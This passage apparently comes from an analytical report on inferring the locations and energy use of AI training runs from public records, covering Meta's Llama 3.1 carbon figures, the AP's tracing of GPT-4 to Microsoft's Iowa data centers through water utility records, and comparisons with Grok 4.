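The second row matches Stanton Springs, Georgia, to three decimal places. Anyone who had tried only that version would think the match was a discovery.

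Other documents support the first row but don't settle the matter. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the previous generation, excludes networking, the rest of the server and cooling from its carbon estimate. The Llama 3.1 model card instead links to a paper on methodology. In the Hugging Face thread *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint*, user mrchrisadams pointed out that the linked paper appears to be about Google, and Meta has not replied there.

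The result also depends on the year of the emission rates. Meta published the card in July 2024, so it may well have used older rates than those in its 2024 site figures. With the sites' 2023 rates, the chips-only calculation no longer matches any of the six. The only site within 2% is again Stanton Springs, at 0.407 tons per MWh.

Meta may not have used a local emissions rate. Within rounding, all three Llama 3.1 models have the same ratio of emissions to chip energy, about 0.41 tons per MWh, even though Meta's paper describes a different type of network for the smaller ones, which suggests a separate cluster. The two Llama 4 models share a ratio of 0.387, close to the US grid average of the early 2020s, which was roughly 0.37 to 0.39. Adding an allowance for overhead to that average would give about 0.41. If Meta used a national rate, readers can infer only the site's country from the emissions.

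This last explanation seems the most likely, because it accounts for both cards without assuming a coincidence in where Meta's clusters were. The test then leaves 16 of Meta's 18 sites possible, or 13 if the national rate means that the run took place in the United States. NVIDIA's copy of the card, *Llama 3.1 70B*, mentions only a "custom built GPU cluster".

The card's one clear advantage was speed. Meta published it with the model, at most a few months after the run ended, while the site figures for 2024 followed almost 14 months later.

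### How reporters placed GPT-4 in Iowa

OpenAI has not disclosed how much energy it used to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, but the training location is public. The Associated Press (AP) reported it that September in *A.I. tools fueled a 34% spike in Microsoft's water consumption* (O'Brien and Fingerhut, 2023), which combined statements by Microsoft and OpenAI with records from a local water utility.

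Microsoft announced in 2020 that it was developing a supercomputer for OpenAI with 10,000 graphics processors, but declined to tell the AP where it was. In late May 2023, its president, Brad Smith, disclosed that the company had built an AI supercomputing center in Iowa exclusively for OpenAI to train GPT-4. A Microsoft executive said in a speech that the model "was literally made next to cornfields west of Des Moines". OpenAI said it completed the training in August 2022.

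The reporters then looked at the West Des Moines Water Works, which had supplied about 11.5 million gallons to Microsoft's cluster of data centers in July 2022, the month before the training ended. That was about 6% of all the water used in the district. According to another document from 2022, the utility and the city would consider more Microsoft data centers only if the company could significantly reduce its peak water use.

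These records were more precise than any of the public electricity figures for hyperscalers, since they covered one month and one group of buildings. But no one could have identified the run from them, because the 11.5 million gallons cooled all of Microsoft's data centers in the cluster, including those that served ordinary cloud customers. The amount also depended on the weather. Microsoft (2025) says its existing Iowa facilities use water for cooling less than 15% of the year, when the temperature is above 85°F (29.4°C). If OpenAI had trained GPT-4 in winter, the run would have needed almost no cooling water.

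The reporters were therefore able to link the water use to the model mainly because of the executives' statements. Smith's disclosure connected the model to a place and OpenAI's date connected it to a month, so the reporters knew which utility to ask and which bill mattered. The water records alone would have shown only that a large customer used a lot of water in a hot July.

The figure in the headline came from Microsoft's annual environmental report. The company's worldwide water consumption rose by 34% from 2021 to 2022, to almost 1.7 billion gallons. Shaolei Ren, a researcher at the University of California, Riverside, told the AP that it was fair to attribute most of the growth to AI. That is plausible for the company as a whole, but it is weak evidence about GPT-4. The increase was about 430 million gallons, and the Iowa supply for July, the month the reporters examined, would have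 been less than 3% of that. Microsoft's reporting year ends in June, so if the 2022 figure followed that calendar, it excluded the July supply.

Smith's statement came about nine months after the training ended, and the AP article about 13 months after. Neither delay was related to a reporting deadline, and both companies could have withheld the location.

### How the two runs compare with newer ones

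Both runs are small by current standards. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's energy use, but unofficial accounts describe about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days. If each chip drew about 0.34 kilowatts, as in the K2 run, and the PUE was 1.1, GPT-4's chips and their share of the cooling would have used 20 to 22 GWh, not counting the rest of the servers. That is about 1% of the 2.15 TWh that Microsoft's data centers in the Des Moines area used in the year to June 2025.

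The next table compares Llama 3.1 405B with the two yardsticks and Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, all relative to Altoona's 2024 consumption.

| Run | Energy | Compared with Llama 3.1 405B | Share of Altoona's 2024 use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | about 30 GWh | 1 | 2% |
| Smaller example run | 216 GWh | 7 times | 14% |
| Grok 4, 2025 | about 310 GWh | 10 times | 20% |
| Larger example run | 1,440 GWh | 47 times | 91% |

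A run as large as Grok 4's would have had a much better chance of standing out in Meta's table. Its 310 GWh is more than the 2024 difference from trend at 15 of the 16 sites, while Llama 3.1 405B's energy use is more than the difference at four. Greater size doesn't help with the carbon method, though, because the ratio of emissions to energy doesn't depend on the size of the run.
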